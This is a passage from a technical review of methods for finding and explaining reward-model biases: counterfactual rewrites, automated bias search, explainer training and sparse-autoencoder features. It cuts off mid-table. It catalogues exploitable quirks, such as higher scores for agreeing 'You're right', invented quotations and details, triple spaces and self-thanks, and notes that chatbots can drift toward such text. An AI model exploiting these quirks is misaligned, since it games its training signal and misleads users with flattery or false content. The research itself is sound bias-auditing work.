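A regularity in the benchmark makes the second possibility a real concern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes surface patterns in a set of texts, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The system keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, it found that every response with the wording of an apologetic refusal had the same label, presumably "preferred". A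 reward model that had learned only to score apologies highly would get such pairs right.

In the part of the benchmark that tests whether a response stays on the subject, nine of the ten strongest patterns the system found concern length or formatting, mostly in the rejected responses. Markdown headers stand out in the part on factual accuracy. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. There may be no such regularities, or a line of code may be unable to express them.

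Ravuru and Srivastava present several of these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model on them. The patterns describe the responses and labels in RewardBench 2, which is a test set rather than a training set, so a given reward model may never have been trained on data with the same regularities. Some of the patterns may not be biases. For example, refusing a dangerous request is a large part of what makes the response better.

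Elsewhere in the paper, Ravuru and Srivastava did test models, and found that a model does not always rely on a pattern that is associated with a label in its training data. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The system found ten patterns in the training data, such as a negation in the second sentence, which goes with "contradicts". They then used a language model to remove each pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. As with the Llama and Gemma reward models, the labels alone cannot explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa.

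They draw a similar lesson from the pattern with the strongest association ("always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second), because neither model passed the test for it. This example is less convincing because removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed for BERT. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to give a clear result.

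For film reviews, the system found words such as "stupid" and "superb", which are strongly associated with negative and positive labels. Removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one point on average, and by the test's criterion, the classifier relied on none of the thirteen patterns that could be checked. But if the edits preserved the review's overall opinion, as the method requires, other words must still have expressed it. A classifier could respond strongly to praise and insults in general and still make the same prediction when one kind of insult is removed.

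## Features that change the score when a response is rewritten

A single counterfactual pair shows whether a reward model relies on an attribute in one particular response. To measure the effect of an attribute A more generally, researchers rewrite many responses so that they gain or lose it, and take the mean difference in score over all prompts x and responses y:

effect of A = mean of [ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ]

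Each difference is between two responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero of the scale cancels out.

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without lists doesn't show that lists change the score, because the two groups may also differ in correctness, as in the example of the strong and weak chatbots. Rewriting the same answer to add or remove a list avoids this problem, but researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it often makes other changes too.

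### Rewriting until the preference flips

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, took pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked. They chose 15 attributes in advance, including harmlessness, clarity and verbosity, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response once for each attribute. GPT-4o first picked out the words most relevant to the attribute, then edited around them to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. Jiang and colleagues call a rewrite that reverses the ranking a counterfactual, and one that doesn't a semifactual. An attribute's flip rate is the share of pairs in which its rewrite reverses the ranking.

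They applied this to three small open reward models. Only one, a version of DeBERTa called v2, was trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. On pairs from that part, v2's preference flipped most often when GPT-4o rewrote the preferred response to be more harmful, less evasive, less sensitive or less neutral. The other two models showed a different pattern. We would expect this difference if flip rates reflect what a model has learned.

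In individual pairs, v2 also scored some rewrites oddly. In one pair, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and v2 sensibly gives the higher score to the response that avoids answering. But that response's score went up when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user, and also when GPT-4o inserted false information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful rewrites in two reward models with eight billion parameters.

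Whether an edit flips the model's preference depends on the gap between the two responses' scores as well as on the attribute. In the imaginary reward model that adds up correctness and lists, removing the list from the correct answer lowers its score from 2.0 to 1.5. The other answer scores 0.5, so the preference doesn't flip, even though the model relies on lists. The same edit would flip a pair with a gap of 0.3. A low flip rate can therefore mean that an attribute has no effect, or that its effect is smaller than the usual gap.

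The rewriting instruction can also contain conflicting requirements. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), a later paper that reuses the instruction, prints a version for improving the lower-scoring response. The language model must make that response better than the other one while changing nothing except the named attribute, which is impossible when changing that attribute isn't enough. On the two parts of HH-RLHF, the average edit distance between a response and its rewrite was 0.61 and 0.65, presumably as a share of the words, so GPT-4o typically changed more than half of the wording. A flip therefore shows that the rewrite as a whole had an effect, but the named attribute may have contributed only part of it.

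### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) deals with unwanted changes by rewriting each response twice. Suppose a response with a numbered list scores 3.0. A language model removes the list and the score falls to 2.8, so the list seems to add 0.2. The language model then puts a list back, and the score rises to 3.6. The first and third versions both have a list, so the 0.6 difference between them must come from other changes, such as corrected spelling. The second version has probably had its spelling corrected too, so it is fairer to compare the second and third versions, which gives 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8 for the list.

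If the response has no list to begin with, the language model adds one and then removes it. With Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives y the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that takes it away, each response contributes

δ = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute,

δ = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not,

and the estimated effect is the average of δ.

The correction can be large. In one example from Reber and colleagues, the reward model ArmoRM gave an untidy answer about the history of first-person shooters a score of 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, it scored 0.147. The estimated effect of the extra length is 0.038 from the single rewrite but only 0.007 from the double rewrite, so most of the gain apparently came from tidier writing.

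Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should make no difference to the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review beginning with "It", with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite changed the opening back to "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0, while comparing the two rewrites would suggest no effect. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos were added. The single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of group averages both moved further from zero as the typos increased.

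Reber and colleagues prove that the average of δ is correct, apart from sampling error, under two conditions. The unwanted changes must be the same on average whether the language model adds or removes the attribute. They must also change the reward model's score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute.

One of their own examples shows how the first condition can fail. An answer introduces a list of what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do, and GPT-4o made it more negative by writing "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. But the negative version is presumably also false. The falsehood appears and disappears with the negative sentiment, so a second rewrite can't separate their effects, and the measured effect of sentiment includes both.

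In the list example, the second condition fails if better spelling adds 0.6 to the score of a response with a list but only 0.2 to one without. Removing only the list from the original response would then have given a score of 2.6, so the list added 0.4 to that response. The 0.8 is what a list adds to the score of well-spelled text.

Some attributes don't apply to every response. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the double rewrite was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and use only datasets where the attribute consistently makes sense.

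When they applied the method to several leading reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than a comparison of group averages suggested. They conclude that the well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of comparing groups. This seems plausible, but "length" here means whatever GPT-4o adds when asked to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, which is strictly impossible. Rewrites that pad answers with repetition might give a different result from rewrites that add useful detail.

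### Searching for biases

Jiang and Reber could test only the attributes they had thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose attributes instead. They call an attribute a bias if it raises the reward model's score but a judge prefers the version with the attribute in fewer than half of the pairs, counting each tie as half. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, so the definition is only as reliable as that model's preferences. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

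The search worked as follows:

1. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as everyday how-to guides and opinions on politicians, and had language models generate prompts for each.
2. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
3. A language model looked at several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that were more common among the low-scoring ones. The researchers had secretly reversed the scores, so these were really features of high-scoring answers. They hoped this would steer it towards undesirable features.
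4. Another language model added each proposed attribute to a sample of answers, and the researchers measured the effect on the reward model and on the judge. They kept the attributes with the best combinations of a high effect and a low win rate.
5. A language model wrote four variations on each survivor, and the researchers tested these in the same way. The main runs had five rounds of testing.

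The remaining attributes then had to pass a stricter check on new prompts, with language models from three companies doing the rewriting. After removing duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind, Wang and colleagues had 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They include ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and telling people who believe in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. An effect counted as significant only if results from at least two of the three rewriting models supported it.

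Wang and colleagues mostly used the original answer as the version without the attribute, so most of their pairs compare an original with a single rewrite. Using three rewriting models gives some protection, because a mistake by one is unlikely to decide the result, but it doesn't help if all three correct typos. This problem is probably smaller than it was for Reber and colleagues, because the original answers came from language models and had fewer typos to correct. When Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how cleanly each pair isolated the attribute, most pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

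It is harder to tell what the search missed, so Wang and colleagues planted biases to see whether it would find them. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They added a bonus to an ordinary reward model's score for responses with the attribute, and replaced the judge with the same model with a matching penalty. They also added random noise to both scores. The first stage of the search, in which a language model proposes attributes, often found the planted one even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute.

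Finding the attribute despite so much noise is less impressive than it sounds. If the scores contained almost no information about the attribute, the language model must have proposed it mainly because it is an obvious way for answers to differ. The result supports Wang and colleagues' modest claim that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious, widespread bias, but we learn little from it about strange biases that rarely appear in ordinary answers.

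Repeated variation may help with those. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each proposing 320 attributes in total. Five rounds with four variations each did better than three rounds with eight, and both did better than a single large round. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative.

### From spelling mistakes to triple spaces

The oddest result came from the prompts about politics. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and a language model proposed spelling mistakes as an attribute. The search then went through four stages:

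| Stage | Attribute | Effect on the reward model | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so neither was a bias. They survived because Wang and colleagues removed at most 40% of the candidates in each round for having a low effect on the reward model, and because the judge penalised both attributes heavily. A search that kept only attributes the reward model already rewarded would have dropped this line of attributes at the start.

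The two versions in each printed example have the same words and differ only in their spaces, so corrected typos or added content can't explain the higher scores. This makes triple spaces a much cleaner test than most attributes. A few lines of code could make the same edit without a language model. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on the other topics, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with them for most, but not all, kinds of conversational prompt that call for plain text.

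The last two rows also show that the final name isn't necessarily the best one. "Extra spacing" had an effect of 0.91, compared with 0.41 for "triple spaces", but the search moved on to the narrower attribute because the judge scored it even lower. Each figure comes from a small batch of prompts, so the difference could be partly chance. If the difference is real, a developer who looked only for triple spaces would miss most of what the reward model scores highly.

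### Names that are too narrow

Wang and colleagues warn that an attribute that passes every test may still be a special case of a wider bias, or may only tend to occur together with the real one. For example, the search found that on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a short quotation from a named official. In one pair, the original answer is that a rumour about the video game Elden Ring can't be verified, and the rewritten answer adds an invented quotation from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes."

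Wang and colleagues suspected that the invented content affected the score more than the quotation did. They wrote a broader attribute by hand, which covered any specific and subtly false details about the event, and tested it in the same way. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. In a single pair, a gap of 2.52 would mean that the reward model gives a 93% probability that an annotator would choose the version with the invented details.

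A feature's name can be too narrow and still pass the tests, because every pair of answers that tests it also tests the wider attribute. For example, adding an invented quotation to an answer also adds an invented detail. Telling the two apart requires a pair in which the added detail is invented but isn't a quotation, such as a false date. If the score rises just as much, it didn't matter that the detail was a quotation.

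Even "invented details" may be too narrow a description of what the reward model prefers. Any specific detail about a made-up event is false, so these prompts can't distinguish a preference for false details from a preference for details of any kind. The second seems more likely to me, because a reward model with eight billion parameters often can't check whether a detail is true. To find out, researchers could compare how the model scores true and false details about real but obscure events.

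Several other candidate features may raise the score only because the reward model gives bare refusals low scores. Many of the original answers are very short refusals. For one prompt about getting into a concert without a ticket, the answer was "I can't fulfill that request." The rewritten version adds a sentence about the mistakes that get people caught, which takes it from 5 words to 29. In another topic, the added sentence advises people distressed by a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional. If bare refusals score low, both additions would raise the score, but so would a harmless sentence of the same length. The rewriting instructions ask for roughly the same length, but adding a sentence to a five-word answer makes it much longer.

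A name can also be too broad. Before the main search, Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on 512 prompts of many types, and the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. So "prefers lists" describes this model on how-to guides but not in general. An average over mixed prompts can hide such a preference. For example, if a tenth of the prompts asked for how-to guides, and lists added 1.0 to the scores of those answers only, the average effect would be 0.1.

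### Training a model to give explanations

Testing an attribute takes many rewrites, and the results usually explain only the response pairs tested. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used these results to train a language model that explains new pairs directly. The language model reads a prompt and two responses, is told which response the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions, called mechanisms, of what the reward model may have favoured. One example is "Restates the original equation before solving it."

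He and colleagues trained the explainer, a language model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate about 4,800 sets of mechanisms written by GPT-4o. It then wrote several mechanisms for each of 4,000 new pairs of responses, and a second language model tested them by rewriting the responses. The second model added the mechanism to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Training then made the explainer more likely to write mechanisms that passed both tests and less likely to write the others.

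They evaluated the result on 300 unseen pairs, with three mechanisms for each. The figures below are percentages for the reward model FsfairX, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

| Source of the mechanisms | Adding test | Removing test | Both tests | Fits the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 74.6 |
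| Explainer after imitating GPT-4o | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 73.6 |
| Explainer after training on rewrites | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 91.6 |

The 48.4% is the best result for any combination of explainer and reward model. For the other two reward models, the best explainers reached 41.4% and 45.3%. Training on rewrites clearly helped, but more than half of the mechanisms still failed at least one test. The tests are lenient, because any change in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests. Some of the rates in the table are well below chance, so He and colleagues presumably counted some mechanisms that couldn't be tested properly as failures.

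The last column gives what He and colleagues call preference prediction accuracy. A language model reads one mechanism and the two responses in random order, then picks the response that better fits the mechanism. The prediction is correct if the reward model scored that response higher. But the explainer already had this information when it wrote the mechanism, so the 91.6% shows only that the mechanisms nearly always describe something the higher-scoring response has more of. The reward model may not rely on that feature. Suppose a reward model checks only correctness, and the correct response uses a numbered list while the incorrect one doesn't. The mechanism "uses a numbered list" would predict the higher-scoring response every time but fail both rewriting tests.

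If both percentages cover the same mechanisms, at least 43% of the mechanisms fit the higher-scoring response but failed a rewriting test. A reader who saw only the two responses and the explanation would find most of these convincing.

### Whether the explanation or the rewriter is at fault

A test can fail even when the explanation is right, because the language model rewriting the response may have changed something else too. To try to prevent this, He and colleagues had the model first quote the words that show the mechanism and then edit around them. On 50 pairs, two language models rated the rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average. One of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, but the other gave almost the same ratings.

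High ratings don't rule out serious mistakes in individual rewrites. In one example from He and colleagues, the question is "Why are waves always on land?" and the mechanism is inviting the user to say which type of wave they mean. The original lower-scoring response ends by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The rewrite adds the invitation but also drops the question about the moon, and the score rises by 2.5. When the rewriter removes a similar invitation from the other response and changes nothing else, the score falls by only 0.3. Much of the 2.5 may therefore come from deleting an irrelevant question. The mechanism passes both tests, but its measured effect in the adding test is probably far too large.

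A correct explanation can also fail a test because the rewrite improves the writing in other ways. Suppose that a mechanism adds 0.4 to the reward model's score, and that any rewrite adds 0.6 by correcting typos. Removing the mechanism then changes the score by −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, so it fails the removing test. In the adding test, the same improvement would let a mechanism that has no effect on the score pass. Requiring both tests offers some protection against such false explanations, but it also rejects some true ones. Rewriting twice, as Reber and colleagues do, would deal with both problems better.

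An explanation can fail the adding test even when it is correct and the rewriting is sound. For the imaginary reward model that requires both correctness and a list, "uses a list" correctly explains the higher score, but adding a list to a wrong answer doesn't raise its score.

The rewriter is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-4o's 35.6% and the trained explainer's 48.4%, because the same language model did the rewriting for both. But some features are easier to edit than others. "Restates the original equation" is easier to add or remove than "understands what the user is worried about", even if the reward model relies more on the second. An explainer that learns from the results of rewriting may therefore learn to name features that are easy to edit, as well as features that matter.

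Researchers could use planted biases, like the ones Wang and colleagues used, to measure how much of the failure rate the rewriter causes. If they add a bonus of 1.0 for lists to a reward model, "uses a list" is by design a correct explanation for many pairs. If that explanation passed both tests only 70% of the time, 48.4% would look much better than it does against a maximum of 100%.

### Retraining on rewritten responses

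If the named attributes are real biases, training against them should improve a reward model. To find likely biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept the mechanisms that passed both tests on pairs where the model had disagreed with the human label. For RM-Mistral-7B, they kept six, including padding, more polished language and overly assertive wording. They then had GPT-4o add these mechanisms, one at a time, to responses that people had rejected. They kept the pairs in which a second check still found the preferred response better, mixed them with the same number of ordinary pairs, and retrained the reward model.

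They also retrained a copy of each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives percentage accuracy on two benchmarks designed to expose biases.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
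| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted data did best in every row, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, at least for FsfairX and Mistral. For Skywork, the advantage over ordinary data is so small that it may be chance. On JudgeBench, which tests general ability to pick the better response, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork.

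These gains are weak evidence that the individual names are right. The researchers trained against all of a model's mechanisms at once, so a few correct ones could account for the whole improvement. A reward model could also fit the targeted pairs very well just by giving lower scores to text with traces of GPT-4o's editing, because GPT-4o edited every rejected response and none of the preferred ones.

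Two other methods show how to reduce this risk. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve some rejected answers and spoil some preferred ones, so the rewritten answer in a training pair can be either the better or the worse one. It also adds pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, to teach the reward model that their differences don't matter there. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to represent attributes such as length and confidence inside a reward model, with a separate term for changes that all rewrites share. The separate term is meant to stop the network from treating traces of rewriting as part of length or confidence.

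Liu and colleagues also tried simply retraining five reward models on a mix of their own counterfactual pairs and ordinary data. Average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, another benchmark for such biases, rose by 2.0 points, mostly because RM-Mistral-7B gained 7.1. Three of the other models gained between 1.1 and 1.5 points, and one lost 0.8.

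## Features inside the model

Rewriting a response to remove a numbered list usually changes other things in it too. Anyone with access to a reward model's weights can instead leave the text alone and switch off the model's internal feature for lists. This changes far less, but it relies on the feature being named correctly, and nobody can tell what a direction in the activations represents from the direction alone.

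### Three ways to connect a feature to a score

The simplest way is to project the feature onto the output weights. Suppose an SAE approximates the final vector h as a sum of features, where feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i. Substituting this sum into r = w · h + b gives

r ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i) + a constant.

Each unit of feature i therefore adds w · d_i to the score. If a list feature has strength 4 in response A and w · d_i is 0.2, the feature adds 0.8 to A's score.

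The sum is approximate because the SAE loses part of h. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an error in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along w, so it barely affects the score. An error along w counts in full, so an SAE can reconstruct activations very well and still get the scores wrong. *IR³* (2026) addresses this by adding a penalty for errors along w to the SAE's training objective.

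Projection is also a poor guide to features from earlier layers, because later layers can amplify, reverse or ignore them. Nadaf projected the Skywork model's activations onto w layer by layer. On average, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. Halfway through the network, the activations may already contain the information that decides the preference, but most of the gap along w has yet to appear.

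Attribution patching takes the later layers into account. One run forwards through the model and one backwards give the slope of the score with respect to every feature's strength. Multiplying a feature's slope by its strength estimates how far the score would fall without that feature:

estimated drop = f_i × ∂r/∂f_i.

This takes little compute, but it assumes that the score changes linearly with a feature's strength. Suppose a list feature adds 1.5 per unit of strength up to 1, and nothing beyond that. At strength 2 the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero, but removing the feature would lower the score by 1.5. Averaging the slopes at strengths 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 gives 0.75, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct 1.5. However, covering thousands of features with only four runs requires shrinking them all together, so the estimates may still mix their effects.

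Deleting a feature measures its effect on the score directly, without an estimate. The researcher subtracts f_i d_i from the activations, runs the remaining layers and compares the new score with the old one. If the score changes, it depended on that direction in that text. Deletion is the best of the three tests of reliance. *SteerRM* (2026) and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suppress features in a similar way to correct reward models.

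A feature may matter even if deleting it doesn't change the score. For example, a model might have two list features and give the same bonus whenever at least one is active. If both are active, the bonus disappears only when both are deleted. Deletion can also produce activations that no real text would produce, so the new score may mean little. Nadaf's library includes a check that flags such cases.

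### Riggs and Brinkmann's study

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a reward model trained on most of HH-RLHF and built on GPT-J, an open language model with nearly seven billion parameters. Brinkmann trained SAEs with 32,000 features each on six of the reward model's layers. Riggs then took the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest score gaps, used attribution patching to pick the 300 most promising of the 32,000 features, and deleted those one at a time. This took about a hundredth of the computing time that deleting all 32,000 would have taken.

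Feature 11612 was active on "I don't know". Deleting it raised one preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the rejected response's score, because the feature wasn't active there. Riggs then wrote new prompts to check the interpretation. For a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both the correct answer and a "yo mama" joke.

Other features led to ways of raising the score without improving the answer. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." raised its score considerably. So did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake, which also worked for questions about whales, planets and *Huckleberry Finn*. Web addresses lowered the score. An answer with made-up addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Separate features responded to "https", the slashes and ".com".

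Deleting the relevant features reduced these effects but rarely removed them. For example, if the thank-you phrase raised an answer's score by 3.0 before the deletion and 1.0 after it, the deleted features would account for two thirds of the effect, and a full explanation would also have to account for the rest. In the actual experiment, Riggs deleted four features connected with the phrase, and only two of the test answers fell back to the plain answer's score. Deleting the five strongest address features didn't fully remove the effect of web addresses either.

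Part of the gap may come from related features that Riggs didn't find. While studying repeated text, he found a second feature for punctuation after a repetition, and deleting both features worked much better than deleting one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, though random directions in a space of that size rarely exceed 0.05. The phrase also makes the answer longer and adds punctuation, so some of the remaining gain may have nothing to do with thanks.

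The test on repeated text is the most convincing because it included cases where deletion should have no effect. On average across five questions and four wordings, deletion had a large effect on answers with exact repeats, a small effect on answers with paraphrased repeats, and no effect on answers without repetition. Features for film titles and famous names had seemed important, but Riggs couldn't use them to write prompts that changed the score as expected. He later suspected that they belonged to a group of features for items in a list.

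### Objections from readers

One reader asked whether the SAEs were necessary. A developer could look through high-scoring answers, notice that many contain "thank you", and add the phrase to other answers to see how their scores change. Riggs and Brinkmann didn't compare their method with this simpler one. Riggs replied that features also reveal accidental changes. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete its final full stop.

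Another reader counted phrases in the training data:

| Phrase | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

The counts show how the model could have learned to penalize web addresses. But a model that used only this rule would get 199 of the 1,139 pairs wrong, about 17%. A model that used only the equivalent rule for "I don't know" would get 42% of those pairs wrong.

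The reader suggested three possibilities for how the model handles the exceptions. The model might get them wrong. The address feature might be active but outweighed by others. Or the feature might be weak or inactive when an address is useful, in which case "web addresses" is too broad a name. Riggs and Brinkmann's experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, but running the model on the 199 exceptions could.

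Given these counts and the Bradley-Terry loss, a model that scored responses only on whether they contained "I don't know" would fit the pairs best with a penalty of log(230/165), about 0.33. Deleting feature 11612 changed one response's score by 1.23, nearly four times as much. That response isn't typical, because Riggs looked first at the examples where deletion had the largest effect. Even so, the feature may respond to something broader than the phrase, such as unhelpful answers in general.

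The same reader pointed out that the invented prompts are unlike the training data. Riggs thought this probably explained the thank-you result, since as far as he knew the assistant in HH-RLHF never thanks itself and then says "No problem!" The model's scores for ordinary answers may be more sensible. But a chatbot trained on the scores can drift towards unusual text that scores well, so strange preferences can matter even if they never affect the training pairs. Riggs also noted that this reward model was weak, so its crude preferences don't show that stronger models have similar ones.

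### Whether contributions match causal effects

Riggs and Brinkmann used an estimate only to choose candidates, which they then tested by deletion. Nadaf's comparison suggests that the deletion test is essential, at least when the estimate comes from projection onto the output weights. Nadaf tested one pair in each of three categories on both reward models. The six rank correlations between contribution and effect ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, so even the highest was close to zero.

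The contributions were also nearly the same for every pair. In both reward models and in all three categories that Nadaf reports, one component of the final layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs. This shows where the model assembles the score, but it doesn't help explain why one response scored higher than another.

The causal test also has problems. The contributions describe only the last token, while the replacement changes a component's output at every position that the two texts share. The two responses have different words at the same positions, so replacing an early component probably scrambles the model's information about which words are in the text. One such replacement produced the 30-unit change in the Skywork helpfulness pair, although the average gap between helpfulness responses was only 6.4. We would expect a much smaller change if the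 replacement had only given the preferred response some of the rejected one's qualities. The large effects in early layers may therefore show mainly that the model depends on information about which words are in the text.

Nadaf tested whole components, not SAE features, and did not test attribution patching. Attribution patching should handle early layers better than projection does, because its slopes are calculated through the later layers. The results are a reason to check contributions by deletion, but they don't show that contributions from SAE features are equally misleading.

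### Building the features into the score

Zhang and colleagues designed a reward model in which each feature's contribution to the score matches its causal effect. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, put an SAE there, and computed the score directly from the SAE's features. Because no later layers remain to compensate for a missing feature, deleting one lowers the score by exactly its strength times its weight.

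The SAE first learned from 50 million passages of web text. Zhang and colleagues then froze its encoder, which turns activations into features, and trained the layers below it and the output weights on about 80,000 preference pairs. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork's larger conventional reward model scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored 72.3. So it seems a developer can make the reward an exact sum of features without losing accuracy, though the two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

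Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for the other responses. But a new weight can only affect the scores of texts where the feature is active, so the experiment shows where the feature is active, not what it represents. A feature for apologetic wording could give much the same result if most of the preferred responses to those prompts are polite refusals.

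An ordinary reward model's score is already an exact weighted sum of the entries of its final vector, and nobody thinks this explains its preferences. The SAE improves on this only if its features mean something to a reader. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE encoder with a random layer of the same size, and the model still scored 68.4. The rewards it assigned were still weighted sums, but there was no reason to expect the terms to match human concepts. The model with the SAE scored 5.2 points higher, which shows that the SAE's features are more useful than random ones but does not show that their names are correct.

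The largest version allows up to 192 active features per response, so comparing two responses can involve a sum of up to 384 terms. A report that lists only the three largest could easily omit most of the difference. A feature's contribution also doesn't predict what happens if someone edits the text. Removing a list from a response changes the strengths of other features, and a feature that had just missed the top 192 may move into it.

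In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison with random directions. They left a language model unchanged and used a ready-made SAE to find 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They measured how far each response's activations pointed along these 256 directions, then trained a small neural network to turn the measurements into a score. The network is nonlinear, so the score is not a simple sum. The table shows percentage accuracy for versions built on Gemma-2-9B.

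| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| All activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The small network's accuracy with random directions comes within three points of its accuracy with the selected ones, and is about the same as with the features' own strengths. Measuring the activations along enough directions, almost any directions, preserves much of their information, and the small network can learn to use it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter.

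Liu and colleagues argue that the SAE directions work better on new kinds of text. When they used the reward models to filter a chatbot's training data, the selected directions beat the full activations by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't include random directions. The method also makes the features harder to name. A response's activations can have a small component along a direction even when the SAE feature is inactive, so a name based on texts where the feature is active doesn't describe everything the small network receives.

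### Testing features through the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on their activations. They ranked the features by

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total strength in the preferred and rejected responses, and C is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating.

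They used these 32 features to find the pairs with the clearest safety differences, swapped the labels on those pairs, and trained new reward models. They compared this with swapping the labels on random pairs and on pairs chosen by the gap between the responses' scores. These are the percentage accuracies for the smaller model after swapping 5% of the labels.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety | General chat |
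|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
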